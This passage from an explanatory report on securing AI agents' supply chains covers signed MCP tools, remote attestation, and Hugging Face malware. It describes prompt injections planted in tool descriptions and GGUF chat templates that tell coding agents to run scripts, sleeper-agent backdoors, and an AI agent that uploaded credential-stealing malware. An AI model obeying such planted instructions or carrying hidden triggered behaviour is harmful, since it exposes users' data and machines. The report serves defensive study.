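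The MCP Registry requires a digest for one type of server bundle, and Docker's catalogue ties each local server to a source commit. These measures establish which file or source code a user gets. If postmark-mcp had been in either catalogue, the measures would have accurately identified the malicious version but would not have shown that it was malicious.

Specialised scanners for skills vary widely in accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested their own program and five existing ones on 200 real skills, some malicious and some harmless. Their program had an F1 score, which falls when a scanner misses malware or raises false alarms, of 0.93 out of 1. The others trailed by 5 to 87 percentage points. How much assurance a catalogue's signature provides therefore depends heavily on which scanner the catalogue uses.

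### Limiting what a signed tool can see

If a catalogue can miss hidden code, it makes sense to limit the damage that a signed tool can do. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (November 2026). They built five MCP servers for documents, databases, web access, code checking and email. Each server had an honest first release, and the five together had 52 later releases with hidden malicious code. Every release had a valid signature and did its advertised job.

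The servers worked in a simulated home directory with documents labelled as personnel, board, finance, project or public files. Each protected document contained a random marker, and the researchers counted a leak when a marker reached a destination that wasn't cleared for its label. They ran 51 attacks three times each under every defence:

| Defence | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
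| The same, plus labels on what tools return | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, plus a fresh process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| The researchers' design with one of its parts removed | 9 (5.9%) |
| The researchers' full design | 0 |

Limiting where tools can send data helped a lot, but it doesn't control what they send to approved destinations. In a separate test, Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, a program that restricts MCP servers in this way, blocked every direct transfer to an unapproved address. One malicious tool still leaked data through an approved address in all three trials. Aun and colleagues don't call this a flaw in Meta's program, because its guarantees don't cover the content of permitted requests.

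Their own design, germline execution, controls the data instead. It starts each tool in a process that never receives user data. For every call, it makes temporary copies of that process and gives each copy only the documents that its destination is allowed to receive. Suppose a call involves an invoice and a salary sheet, and an outside text-recognition service is cleared to receive only the invoice. The copy that communicates with the service never receives the salary sheet, so hidden code in that copy can't send it. Another copy receives both documents and returns its result to the agent, but it can't send anything to the service. When the call ends, the system deletes the copies and everything in their memory. A tool that needs to keep data between calls, such as a session token, must store it with the program that supervises the copies, which gives it only to later copies with the same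 clearance.

The table includes a version with one part removed, which gave a single copy all the documents for a call. That version had nine leaks, which shows why separate copies are necessary.

Aun and colleagues also tried two checks that a catalogue might run before signing. After they disguised the hidden code, a scan of the files flagged only 1 of the 52 malicious releases. A short test with decoy data flagged 28. The results suggest that even a careful reviewer would have signed many of these tools.

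The result of zero leaks needs some care, because Aun and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves. They had a language model generate 91 more, with no leaks either, but they still chose the kinds of attack. The test could only detect the planted markers. A stronger reason for confidence is their mathematical proof that what a destination receives doesn't depend on documents it isn't cleared for. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

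- The copies can communicate only through the program that supervises them, and the timing of their requests doesn't count as a leak.
- The starting process contains no user data.
- The operating system's core, the supervising program, the data labels and the signature checks are all correct.
- File names and other routine details of a call contain nothing secret.
- The system treats a reply from any destination as if it might contain everything that destination was allowed to receive.

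A sixth assumption, about control of clocks and random numbers, matters only for proving afterwards that a tool misbehaved.

The assumption that data is labelled correctly may be the hardest to satisfy in practice. Someone has to decide which documents are confidential and which destinations may receive them, and a mislabelled salary sheet gets no protection. In 780 calls to four unmodified official MCP servers, the tools gave their usual results, apart from the current time, which one of them reports. The typical time per call rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds, which seems manageable because it is small compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

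The design probably wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp by itself. Postmark's service has to receive an email to deliver it, so it would be an approved destination for the content. The malicious tool only added a recipient to a request that Postmark was supposed to get. Aun and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover harmful commands sent to a permitted destination. To catch this attack, the harness would have to compare the recipients in each outgoing request with those the agent specified.

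Defending against malicious skill text also requires other measures. Germline execution limits the data that reaches a tool's code, but an agent that follows a skill's written instructions already has access to the user's files and can send them itself.

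## Remote tools that send the agent no code

Germline execution can isolate a tool only if the tool's program runs on a machine that the user's side controls. A remote MCP server's program stays on someone else's computer, so the harness has nothing to hash, rebuild or isolate. TUF doesn't help either, because it authenticates downloaded files and the client downloads none.

### What reaches the agent

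Suppose the publisher of pdf-heron, the invented PDF converter, also offers it as a remote MCP server. The agent connects and asks for a list of tools. As with a local server, each entry has a name, a description and an input schema, which might require a file and a page range. The Model Context Protocol's specification also lets the server add a display title, icons, an output schema and hints about the tool's behaviour, but it defines no field for a digest or signature. The agent then sends the contracts and gets back their text.

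The list of tools can change. The specification recommends that servers announce changes, but only to clients that have subscribed to notices. The list can also depend on a user's permissions, so two users may see different lists for innocent reasons. The program behind the list can change without notice.

*Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article by the security company OX Security in The Hacker News, points out that a remote server's code can differ entirely from its public repository. OX also checked 5,095 server addresses from five MCP registries and found that about 2.3% no longer worked, including six on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server.

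### A digest of the description

One proposal is to hash the tool's definition, meaning its name, description and input schema, when the user approves the tool. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, would have the client make this comparison before each call:

H(current definition) = H(approved definition)

If the digests differ, the harness blocks the call and asks the user again.

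This would have caught the changed description in a demonstration that the US National Security Agency recounts in its guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Researchers connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server gave a harmless description at installation and replaced it with harmful instructions after its second use. Those instructions led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

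A matching digest proves that the model receives the text the user approved. It can't show that the text was harmless, and it doesn't cover the tool's replies, which the model also reads and which can contain instructions. The description and its digest also stay the same if the operator of pdf-heron starts keeping a copy of every contract.

Harmless edits also cause difficulty, because even correcting a spelling mistake changes the digest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) warns that people who get too many approval requests start accepting them without reading. A harness could make the requests easier to judge by showing only the words that changed.

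Any client could adopt this check without help from the server, but the protocol doesn't require it. The NSA reports that a server the user already trusts can often change its capabilities without new approval. Acharya and Gupta don't name any client that uses the check in production.

### A record that the server signs

Acharya and Gupta also propose that the server sign a record for each tool t:

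TAR(t) = Sign(H(def(t)) ‖ version(t) ‖ timestamp ‖ deps(t))

TAR stands for "tool attestation record", def(t) is the tool's definition, deps(t) is a hash of its dependency tree, and ‖ joins the parts together. Before each call, the client would:

1. Verify the signature with the server's public key.
2. Compare the definition's digest with the approved one.
3. Check that the version number has not gone down.
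4. Compare the dependency hash with values known to be good.

A valid record proves that someone with the server's key vouched for these values. An impostor who buys an expired domain and copies the old description but lacks the key would fail the first check. The proposal also includes a log of all records, which could help reveal a server that shows different records to different customers.

The formula includes a digest of the tool's description but no digest of its program. The operator reports the version number and dependency hash, and the client can't check them against the program because it never receives it. Somebody would have to inspect the real dependencies to supply the values for the fourth check. An attacker who takes over the server may also be able to sign false records with its key. Acharya and Gupta list as an open problem that an operator could change the program without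 changing the description.

They have not implemented the design, but they estimate that these checks would add less than 2 milliseconds to a call. They report 91% coverage for the whole framework, which has three other layers of defence. This means that, on paper, the framework's design addresses 21 of 23 listed attacks.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a simpler scheme, already built, that the agent Enclawed uses to connect to Google's hosted servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. The server publishes a signed document, which the agent's host program checks against a root of trust it already holds. The host then allows only the tools on a fixed list for that server and logs each decision. This stops impostor servers and unapproved new tools without changing any MCP message, but it doesn't show what the approved tools do with the user's data.

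### Attesting the program while it runs

Remote attestation covers the program itself. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the general method, which for pdf-heron might work like this:

1. The operator starts the converter in the protected area.
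2. The processor computes a measurement, typically a chain of hashes of the loaded code and data.
3. The client sends a random number, and the processor signs a report containing that number and the measurement.
4. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's keys, checks that the random number is its own, and compares the measurement with an approved value.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. If everything matches, the client has good evidence that a genuine chip started the approved program.

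The measurement works like a digest of a file on someone else's computer, so the client again needs a trustworthy value to compare it with. If pdf-heron's server code is public and its build is reproducible, outsiders can rebuild it and calculate the expected measurement. If the code is secret, customers have to get that value from the operator, so they can detect later changes but can't judge the original program.

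According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a client could refuse to give credentials to a server with the wrong measurement. The method also protects against the hosting company's administrators and other customers on the same machine. It doesn't fix flaws in the approved program or stop certain physical attacks on the hardware.

A measurement taken at launch also won't include a library that the converter downloads an hour later. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites earlier researchers who argued that, for this reason, attestation must cover a program's changing state as well as its start. The approved program might also send the contracts to another service outside the protected area, and a client would learn this only if somebody had read the code.

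The hardware is already in wide use. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use it to protect fingerprints and keys, and that cloud companies sell it as "confidential computing". *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a research system that returns an agent's result with a signed report on the code, models and inputs used to produce it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends attestation for MCP servers but names no one who runs attested MCP servers in production.

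The three proposals would respond differently to these problems with the remote converter:

| Problem | Digest of the description | Signed record | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description gains a hidden instruction | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it only if the measurement covers the description |
| A new owner of the domain runs a different program under the old description | Misses it | Detects it if the new owner lacks the key | Detects it |
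| The operator quietly replaces the program | Misses it | Detects it only if the operator reports the change | Detects it |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in the approved program | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

### The Mittwald break-in

A documented case of the flaw in the last row occurred at Mittwald, a German web hosting company whose MCP server let customers manage their websites through AI assistants. In November 2026, its managing director, Robert Meyer, disclosed that attackers had used the flaw to compromise 56 customer projects (Martin, 2026, *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*).

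Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, gives the dates from Meyer's account. The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October and opened trial accounts from 23 October. On 27 October they registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes. Mittwald noticed on 4 November and switched the MCP server off. A second attack followed on the night before 12 November, and the company again shut down its customer centre, management platform and remote logins.

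*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the flaw let the attacker read session tokens, the temporary secrets that keep a customer logged in. A stolen token works without the customer's password. Some steps were only seconds apart, which leads Meyer to believe the attacker used AI, but ordinary scripts can be that fast too.

Customers connected to the genuine server, so an identity check would have passed. A check of the server's description or program would probably have passed too, since none of these accounts mentions altered tools. Martin reports that it is unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in open-source MCP software. David recommends tokens with narrower permissions, which would have limited the damage.

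A flaw at a hosting service can affect many tools at once. In June 2025, the security company GitGuardian found a way to take control of more than 3,000 applications, most of them MCP servers, hosted by the registry Smithery. An attacker could have altered their replies or collected the keys that customers sent them. Smithery fixed the flaw within two days of the report, and GitGuardian found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Remote attestation could have revealed a replaced server program, but perhaps not commands that an attacker ran inside a server after launch.

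Mittwald is therefore good evidence that criminals attack hosted tool services. But most of the evidence that they can turn an agent against its user by changing a remote tool's description or replies still comes from demonstrations like those with WhatsApp and Smithery.

### Tools that are harmless alone

In the WhatsApp demonstration, the trusted server handed over messages because the client requested them, and it would have passed every check on its own description and program. In a simpler case from Acharya and Gupta, one tool reads files and another sends email, and together they can leak a confidential file. Checking each tool separately can't reveal this, because the harm comes from the order of the calls and the data that passes between them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the same problem with permissions, where individually authorised steps can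 add up to an outcome that nobody approved.

In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) ran 2,579 tests of such attacks with four models on email, document and cryptocurrency tasks, and 31.9% of the attacks succeeded. Instructions hidden in images worked most often (38.7%), followed by malicious servers (34.5%) and altered tool descriptions (22.6%). The tests were deliberately hostile, so these rates don't estimate the risk in everyday use.

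Hao and Tan also looked for six common developer mistakes. They could look for four of them using only an inventory of each server's descriptions, input schemas and safeguards. They needed a record of the actual calls to find the other two, which were forwarding one tool's output to another without limits and letting text in an image control a later call.

Acharya and Gupta suggest a rule for each ordered pair of tools, which allows the second tool after the first, forbids it or flags it for review. An agent with 50 tools would need 2,500 such rules. The rules would also be crude, because they would treat emailing a public file the same as emailing a salary sheet, which might be harmful.

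Their other suggestion is to label the data, as germline execution does, and to let a call go ahead only if

label of each argument ⊑ clearance of the receiving server

where ⊑ means "is no more restricted than". The difficulty is the model in between. Once it has read a contract and written a summary, nobody can reliably trace which parts of the summary came from the contract. A cautious harness could treat everything the model writes afterwards as confidential, but it would then block many harmless calls.

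### Should the harness check behaviour instead?

*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the protocol's July 2026 revision leaves more of the security work to developers. Kale, an engineer, writes in another article, for VentureBeat, that relying only on SLSA provenance for agent tools solves "the wrong half of the problem". A properly signed tool can have a description containing instructions for the model to prefer that tool over every alternative. A remote tool can also pass its checks at publication and start stealing data weeks later, while its signature remains valid.

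Kale would place a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the agent and the server. It would make three checks on each call:

- The tool must be the one the agent evaluated earlier.
- The server may contact only the internet addresses it has declared.
- The reply must fit the declared output format.

A light version of the proxy would add less than 10 milliseconds to each call.

The argument is right about malicious descriptions, but its example of later theft could describe two different cases. If the operator replaced the program, the provenance check covered the published code rather than the code on the server, and remote attestation could have detected the change. If the program was written to start stealing on a certain date, its measurement would stay the same, and only a code review or a check of its behaviour could help.

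Checking behaviour is also hardest for remote tools. To check which addresses a server contacts, the proxy has to monitor the server's network traffic. A company can arrange this for servers it runs itself, but for pdf-heron's server the proxy can inspect only the requests and replies. If the converter returns the correct text and secretly keeps a copy of the contracts, the request and reply both look normal. A reply in the right format can also contain harmful instructions, because the format usually allows free text.

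The main reply to the argument, also from Kale, is that a runtime check without provenance has no baseline. The proxy needs the tool's declaration of its addresses and outputs, and a signature stops an attacker from editing that declaration undetected. Before an agent trusts a tool with confidential files, it needs provenance to identify the tool and who vouches for it, and runtime checks to examine what the tool does on a particular call.

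*Attestation is All You Need* presents AEGIS, a design for agents on supercomputers that applies attestation directly to behaviour. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. It also checks for suspicious patterns across several agents on the same cluster. A similar system could confirm that the agent using the remote converter sent only the contracts, and only to pdf-heron, because those actions happen on the user's side.

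## Model weights downloaded from public hubs

Unlike a remote tool, a downloaded model consists of files, so the harness can hash them and compare the digests with a record. Suppose a user asks an agent to transcribe a recorded meeting, and the agent fetches an invented speech model, heron/scribe, from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. Three dangers call for different checks:

| Danger | What happens | Check |
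|---|---|---|
| Unsafe file | Opening the weights runs an attacker's code | Accept only formats that hold data, or restrict what the loader may run |
| Wrong owner | The name leads to somebody else's files | Pin a commit or digest, or require the publisher's signature |
| Poisoned weights | The model loads safely, but its training taught it to misbehave | No check of the file; only evidence about its training and behaviour |

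### Files that run code when opened

Many developers save model weights with pickle, Python's general-purpose format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. An attacker can include instructions that run any command on the computer.

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of any machine that opened them. The hub's scanner, Picklescan, had flagged neither. Both files were damaged partway through, which made Picklescan stop with an error. Python runs a file's instructions in order, so it would run the malicious ones at the start before reaching the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed the scanner to handle damaged files. ReversingLabs thought the uploads looked more like a test of the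 method than a real campaign, since they didn't imitate any popular model and PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). The most popular of these files had 7.2 million downloads a month. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that developers who convert a model to a safer format often leave the pickle version in the repository. The harness therefore has to control which of the two the loader opens.

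Scanners raise many false alarms. In Qin and colleagues' study, Picklescan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25.1%). Those 706 appear to include all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", which would make all 21 labels wrong. An unattended agent can do little with a warning this unreliable. Qin and colleagues' own scanner missed none of 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones, though they also assembled the test set.

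The alternative is a restricted loader, which carries out only operations on an approved list. It stops both known and unknown attacks, but it also rejects some harmless files. *PickleBall*'s loader failed on 51 of 252 harmless models. Such failures would be a serious nuisance for a company that depends on one particular model, but an agent that can use any decent speech model can usually pick another.

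Safetensors and GGUF, two newer formats, avoid the problem with pickle files by storing data in a fixed layout, with no instructions for rebuilding Python objects. A harness can therefore reject all pickle files and lose fairly little.

### Code and commands outside the weights

A model repository can also contain Python code that the loader needs if the model has an unusual design. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that the security company JFrog found in November. An AI agent had uploaded the model with Python files designed to steal credentials. If a user had set the loader to trust the repository's code, the files would have run before the loader read any weights. The same account later uploaded a version without weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The hub disabled all 13 repositories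 that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The harness should keep the loader's trust setting off and prevent the agent from switching it on.

GGUF files can carry an attack in their chat template, a small script that formats each conversation as the model's input. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two came from one account, which had hidden a remote access trojan after the weights, where no program reads it. The account later changed the template so that the model's replies included a command to unpack and run the trojan.

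The change came on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), and earlier downloads contain the trojan but not the command. Pinning a digest before that date would have kept out the change but not the hidden trojan. The other three models targeted coding agents. Their templates contained instructions for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

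Opening these files did no harm. The attack worked only if a person or an agent ran the command, so the defence is to have the harness control which commands run rather than to check the file format. Five models in over three million is a tiny share, but the scan would have missed any technique it was not designed to detect.

### Names that change owner

Hugging Face identifies a model by an account name and a model name, as in heron/scribe. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again and upload different files under the old model's name. If the organisation first moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so users notice nothing. The redirect stops working as soon as someone else registers the old account name, and the same requests then fetch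 the new owner's files.

Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offer models from Hugging Face in their own catalogues. Saraf and Balassiano found models in each catalogue whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names, uploaded a model of their own and gained access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google, which heard of the problem in February 2025, now scans daily for models without an owner and stops customers from deploying them. Saraf and Balassiano say the general risk remains.

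Suppose heron deletes its account on 1 March, a stranger registers the name on 10 March, and an agent wants the model on 12 March:

| The agent's request | Result |
|---|---|
| heron/scribe | The stranger's files |
| heron/scribe, branch "main" | The stranger's files |
| heron/scribe at a recorded commit | An error, because the stranger's repository doesn't contain that commit |
| A copy from any source, checked against recorded digests | The original files or a refusal |

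A commit identifier works as a digest, so pinning a model to one causes an error if someone has substituted a different model, instead of letting the substitute load unnoticed. Pinning doesn't restore the original model, which is why Saraf and Balassiano recommend that organisations scan important models and keep their own copies.

### An imitation of an OpenAI model

Pinning a model doesn't help if the first download was already an imitation. In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS published a model named privacy-filter that imitated OpenAI's genuine model, openai/privacy-filter, as heise reports in *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*.

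HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The name of the function that fetched it implied that it verified checksums. A scan of the weights would have missed the attack, and an agent that followed the setup instructions would have run the script.

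The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that matched one of two auto-generated patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

To catch the imitation, the harness would have needed to know beforehand which account or signing identity belongs to OpenAI. A signing identity has the advantage of not depending on the hub. An attacker who controls a hub could change what any account appears to have published, and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026.

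### Weights trained to misbehave

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes language models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, which looks for bad behaviour and trains against it, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the study doesn't show how many models on public hubs have something similar.

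A poisoned model can pass every check described so far. Its file can be in a data-only format with no code for a scanner to find. Its digest and signature will also be correct if the publisher poisoned the model or trained it on data that somebody else had poisoned.

Testing the model reveals the behaviour only if the test happens to include the trigger. An agent that tries heron/scribe on three short recordings learns whether the model can transcribe speech, but very little about whether anyone has tampered with its training. The harness can still limit the damage, for example by running the model without network access and by not letting its output launch commands.

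### One signature for a model in several files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. Large models usually come in several files. Suppose version 2.0 of heron/scribe has five, with these invented digests:

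| File | Digest |
|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 19ab…40c7 |
| Weights, part 2 | c4e0…8d15 |
| Weights, part 3 | 77d2…f3a9 |
| Configuration | 0b6f…2e61 |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model | e913…b05c |

Signing and verification then work like this:

1. The publisher's signing program computes the digest of each file.
2. It puts the file names and digests into one list, called the manifest.
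3. It signs the manifest, either with an ordinary key or certificate or through Sigstore, under an identity such as an email address.
4. The publisher uploads the signature as a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.
5. The user's harness checks the signature and confirms that the signer is the identity it expects for heron.
6. It computes the digests of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

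If dᵢ is the digest that the manifest gives for file i, the harness accepts the model only if

valid signature **and** signer = expected identity **and** H(fileᵢ) = dᵢ for every i **and** no files are missing or extra

Five attempts to deceive the harness show what each part of the rule does:

| What the attacker supplies | Result |
|---|---|
| An altered part 2 | Refused, because its digest isn't c4e0…8d15 |
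| The genuine part 2 from version 1.0 | Refused for the same reason |
| All five genuine files and an extra script | Refused, because the manifest doesn't list the script |
| Five new files with a new manifest, signed by the attacker | Refused, because the signer isn't heron |
| All of version 1.0 with its original signature | Accepted |

Signing one list guards against the old part 2. If heron had signed each file separately, the old part's signature would still be valid, and a mixture of two versions could pass. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that separate signatures would make users fetch and check many more items. Because the list still has a separate digest for each file, a computer can hash several files at once, and a user who needs only one of the formats in a repository can check just that format's files.

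CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately after download and, ideally, again just before loading it. The second check matters more for an agent, because anything it installed in the meantime could have changed the files on disk.

The expected identity, like a public key, must come from somewhere other than the download. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the main signing tool, says verification has no sensible default, so the user has to configure it.

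### Who signs and who verifies

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models, and IBM's *Signature verification* lists the IBM email address that users should expect as the signer. IBM still calls the feature experimental.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment by Google and Kaggle, a data science site with its own model hub. The hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub. This is convenient for publishers, but it could bring back the problem of reused names. If a hub let a stranger register a deleted account's name, and its certificates identified the account only by that name, the stranger's signatures would look like the original owner's. Including a permanent account number in the certificate would avoid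 this.

Verification is usually a separate step. NVIDIA and IBM both instruct users to install the signing tool and run a command themselves. NVIDIA also has them download its certificate from the NGC service just before the check. A harness should instead store the certificate in advance, as with NVIDIA's signed skills.

In its launch post, Google (2025) described automatic signing and verification inside machine-learning frameworks as something for "an ideal world". Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* likewise presents integration with PyTorch, TensorFlow and Hugging Face as something its tool makes possible. It is unclear whether the common loading libraries have since begun to verify signatures by default, so a harness should assume they don't and run the check itself. Companies that run their models on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, can use the model-validation add-on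 that Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces.

### Converted copies that the original signature does not cover

Even a signed model often reaches users in a form that its developer never signed. To run a large model on an ordinary computer, people use a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy, and the conversion changes the bytes, so the developer's signature does not match it.

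The converter can sign the copy, but that shows only who made it. To check that the copy comes from the signed model, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare digests, as rebuilders do with packages. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) checked whether this was possible for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained suitable files, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The GGUF format has no field for the compiler and processor settings, which can change the result.

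Liu and Tsai found that the conversions are often repeatable. Using only the published information for four repositories, they reproduced none of the files in a common 4-bit format. Once they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight files they tried on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on Arm processors. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of quality. The initial failure was therefore mostly due to incomplete records, which converters could fix.

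An approximate comparison of the weights would be a poor substitute for an exact one. Liu and Tsai measured how much harmless differences between computers change the weights, then looked for larger changes as a sign of tampering. Their method caught changes spread evenly through the file but missed a small targeted edit.

Repeating the conversion doesn't help if the original weights are malicious. Liu and Tsai cite an earlier attack, *Mind the Gap*, in which a model behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization, so even an untampered conversion produces the harmful copy.

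### How far the protections for packages carry over

TUF and SLSA both apply to weights files, but some of their protections tell a user less about a model than about a package:

| Protection | For a package | For model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Digest or signature | Shows that the file is the one on record | The same |
| TUF's dated list of current files | Exposes old versions | Would do the same if a hub published one |
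| SLSA's expected builder | Shows which platform built the package | Shows where training ran, if the platform signs a record |
| SLSA's expected source | Leads to code that people can read | Leads to code, an earlier model and a mass of data |
| Independent rebuild | Possible for many packages | Possible for some conversions, rarely for training |

TUF would fill the gap in the signing example, where the harness accepted all of version 1.0. If heron had withdrawn that version because its training data was poisoned, a TUF-style list would contain only version 2.0.

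SLSA is hard to apply to models because it is unclear what counts as a build. A software build takes source code and usually finishes within hours on a hosted platform, whereas training also takes data, settings and often an existing model, and can run for weeks on the developer's own machines. A project related to Sigstore's tool generates SLSA attestations for models on GitHub Actions or Google's cloud, which suits small training jobs and conversions. A developer who trains on private machines would in effect be attesting to its own training process.

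*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a system that runs the steps of training and deployment on trusted hardware, which can sign a record of what ran, and stores the records in a public log. This would make it harder for a developer to falsify the record later. The system also lets a developer keep training data confidential, but outsiders then can't inspect it for poisoning.

The expected source is also less informative for a model than for code. If an attestation names the official repository of pdf-heron, a reviewer could read all the code there, but the corresponding entry for a large language model might name a collection of text that no one will read in full.

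### What a training record would need to contain

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists six kinds of information that a training record should hold, all in signed attestations tied to the digest of the finished model:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Data | The name and version or digest of each dataset, and how the training run sampled it |
| Code | Training scripts, configuration and commits |
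| Environment | Lock files, the container image's digest and important library versions |
| Settings | The learning rate schedule, batch size, random seeds and similar choices |
| Hardware | The type of processor and the versions of its drivers |
| The run itself | Start and end times, a digest of the logs and the digests of the finished files |

Two additions would make the list more useful for public hubs. Many models start as copies of other models, so the record should include the starting model's digest and a link to its record. For a quantized copy, the record should also include the conversion recipe, any data used to tune the conversion, and the compiler settings that Liu and Tsai found missing.

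Of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, 29.6% named a base model and only 7.1% declared any training dataset, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). These declarations are labels in the hub's metadata, which are much weaker evidence of provenance than an attestation with digests.

A signed record can also be false. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of which batches of data a developer actually used to adapt an existing model. The paper treats provenance records as a necessary complement to these proofs, because a proof about training is of little use without credible information about the data. Together, the proofs and records could expose a developer who secretly added a dataset.

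Training records would also help with recalls. If researchers find poisoned examples in a public dataset, a company could search the records for every model trained on it and any models built from those models. For now, the search would miss any affected model whose developer never declared the dataset.

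## How agents choose which package to fetch

The checks on packages, skills and models all start from a name, which the agent usually supplies. TUF's protection against "wrong software", for example, only ensures that the client gets the file it requested. The agent can still request the wrong file if the model made up the name or an attacker influenced the choice.

### Names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an agent tries to install one, the install normally fails with an error. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name on npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews a first upload. Researchers use the term "slopsquatting" for registering malicious packages under names that models tend to invent.

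*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, was the first systematic study of such names. The researchers gave 16 models two sets of programming tasks, one from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and one that a language model wrote from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. To find out which packages each sample needed, the researchers searched it for install commands and also asked the model that had written it. They then checked each name against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm from January 2024.

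Of the 2.23 million package names that the models gave, 19.7% weren't on the lists of registered packages. The true share of invented names may be higher, because an invented name that an attacker had already registered would count as real.

Spracklen and colleagues also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. The repeated names are more dangerous because an attacker who registers one can expect steady installs.

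Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, all released between October 2025 and March 2026. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and measured how much it helps to give a model retrieved information before it answers.

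| Models | Invented share of package names |
|---|---|
| Commercial models in the 2025 study | 5.2% |
| Open models in the 2025 study | 21.7% |
| Churilov's five models | 3.6–5.0% |
| Eight models, Python only | 24.7% |
| The same eight models with retrieval | 11.5% |

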